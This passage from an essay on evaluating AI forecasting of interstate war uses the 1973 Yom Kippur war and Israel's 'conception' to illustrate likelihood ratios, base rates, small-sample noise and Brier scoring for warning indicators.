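Seeing the indicator would raise a 20% estimate to 22% if the ratio is 1.1, and to 78% if it is 14. So even after the considerable work of assembling twenty crises, the analyst couldn't tell whether the indicator is nearly worthless or close to decisive. With 50 wars and 50 peaceful crises in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 2.3 and 7.1. But there haven't been 50 recent wars between states, and certainly not since the cutoff of a current model.

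Luck is more likely to mislead testers when they try many indicators. If 200 worthless indicators each appeared in half of all crises, whether or not war followed, on average about one of them would still appear in at least six more of the ten wars than of the ten peaceful crises. A tester who reported only the best indicators would include some of these accidents. Testers usually guard against this by choosing indicators on one half of the cases and measuring them on the other half, but this makes the samples even smaller.

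Wars are also rarer among real crises than in a matched sample. In the example, eight of the ten alarms are correct. If only one crisis in 20 led to war, 200 crises would include ten wars and 190 peaceful crises. There would be alarms in eight of the wars and 38 of the peaceful crises, so only 8 of the 46 alarms, or 17%, would be correct. The share of correct alarms in a matched sample therefore doesn't carry over to the real world, although the likelihood ratio does.

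Testers could get more cases by using smaller events, such as monthly rises in violence. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* includes hundreds of these. Testing on them would show whether a model can write diagnostic conditions at all, but it would be weaker evidence of whether the model can do so for invasions, because the signs of a militia offensive in Somalia may have little in common with the signs that an army is preparing to cross a border.

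### October 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Israel had received a firm warning only that morning and had not called up most of its reserves. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Testers can't use the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to test a current model, because its training data will include many accounts of the war. No model trained only on older text has a training cutoff in the right decade, and a surprise attack on two fronts on a holy day would be easy to recognise even with the names changed. But testers can use the case to try out the score sheet, because Israeli intelligence had an explicit condition that it expected Egypt to meet before attacking.

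The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, described this condition in its first report in April 1974. Israeli officers called it "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep inside Israel and disable the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch a major attack without Egypt. In practice, analysts watched for long-range bombers and for missiles that could threaten Israeli cities. The conception drew on a very well-placed Egyptian source, who had reported that Egypt's leaders thought this way.

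On the form from the previous section, the conception would look roughly like this, although Israeli analysts didn't use numbers:

| Part of the form | Israeli view |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and its probability | Egypt starts a major war soon: low |
| Condition | Egypt acquires aircraft and missiles that can strike deep inside Israel |
| Probability of war if met | Much higher |
| Probability of war if not met | Close to zero |

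The last row was the mistake. In October 1972, President Anwar Sadat told his generals that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had. He planned a limited war, in which his army would cross the canal and hold a strip of land protected by its anti-aircraft missiles. This plan didn't require destroying Israeli airfields. The Agranat Commission found that the conception had become obsolete and that intelligence officers had not re-examined it properly as circumstances changed.

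The condition was fairly easy to observe, because Israel could track deliveries of aircraft. But it had no threshold. In 1973 Egypt received French-made Mirage fighters from Libya and Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, and two graders could easily disagree about whether these deliveries met the condition. In theory its lead time was excellent, since pilots need months to learn to fly new bombers, but it gave no warning.

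If the graders decide that the deliveries fell short, the condition also gets a perfect score on false alarms, because it was never met. Any indicator that never appears would get the same score, so nobody should read that score alone.

The condition fails on diagnosticity. Once Sadat had chosen a limited war, the lack of bombers was about as likely if he meant to attack as if he didn't, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. Israeli intelligence treated it as close to 0. One war isn't enough to establish a likelihood ratio, but Sadat's new plan explains why this ratio had changed.

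This error also reduced the effect of all the other evidence. By early October, Israeli intelligence knew that Egypt had massed an exceptional force along the canal, officially for an exercise, and that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Suppose these signs together had a likelihood ratio of 10. An analyst who started at 10% would have reached 53%, while one who put the chance of war without the bombers at 0.1% would have reached only 1%. In an assessment on 5 October, Israeli military intelligence acknowledged that the deployment along the canal looked offensive, but still rated war as unlikely because it saw no change in Egypt's own view of the balance of forces.

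The conception had been right before. Egypt had seemed to threaten war in late 1971, in late 1972 and in the spring of 1973. On the last occasion Israel raised its readiness at considerable cost, although its intelligence chief thought war unlikely, and no attack came. If a forecaster relying on the conception had said 5% each time, and again in October 1973, the first three forecasts would have earned Brier scores of 0.0025 and the fourth 0.9025, for an average of 0.23. A constant forecast of 25% would have averaged 0.19. On a test set that ended in the summer of 1973, however, the first forecaster would have scored far better, with an average of 0.0025 against 0.0625.

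The CIA lists the fear of crying wolf among the barriers to warning, and Israel's alert in spring 1973 shows how that fear can grow. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) adds the failure to heed minority views. On 1 October 1973, for example, a junior Israeli intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack, and his superior did not pass the paper on.

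American analysts ultimately did no better. Declassified records show that in May the State Department's intelligence bureau had judged that war by the autumn was more likely than not. But on 6 October the Watch Committee, the warning body for which Grabo worked, still saw no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

A better list of conditions might not have prevented the surprise. The Soviet evacuation was observable, but it began less than two days before the attack, and Israel planned on about 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves. Another quarrel between Sadat and Moscow could also have explained the evacuation, since he had expelled most of his Soviet military advisers the year before. The troops massed earlier, but their presence was consistent with the exercise.

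The form would have exposed the weak point sooner. An analyst would have had to write down the probability that Egypt would go to war without the bombers and defend a figure near zero, and a colleague could have asked what Egypt might try with the weapons it already had. An expiry date would also have helped. If the conception had been set to lapse after a year unless new reporting supported it, analysts would have had to reassess Egypt's intentions after Sadat's meeting with his generals.
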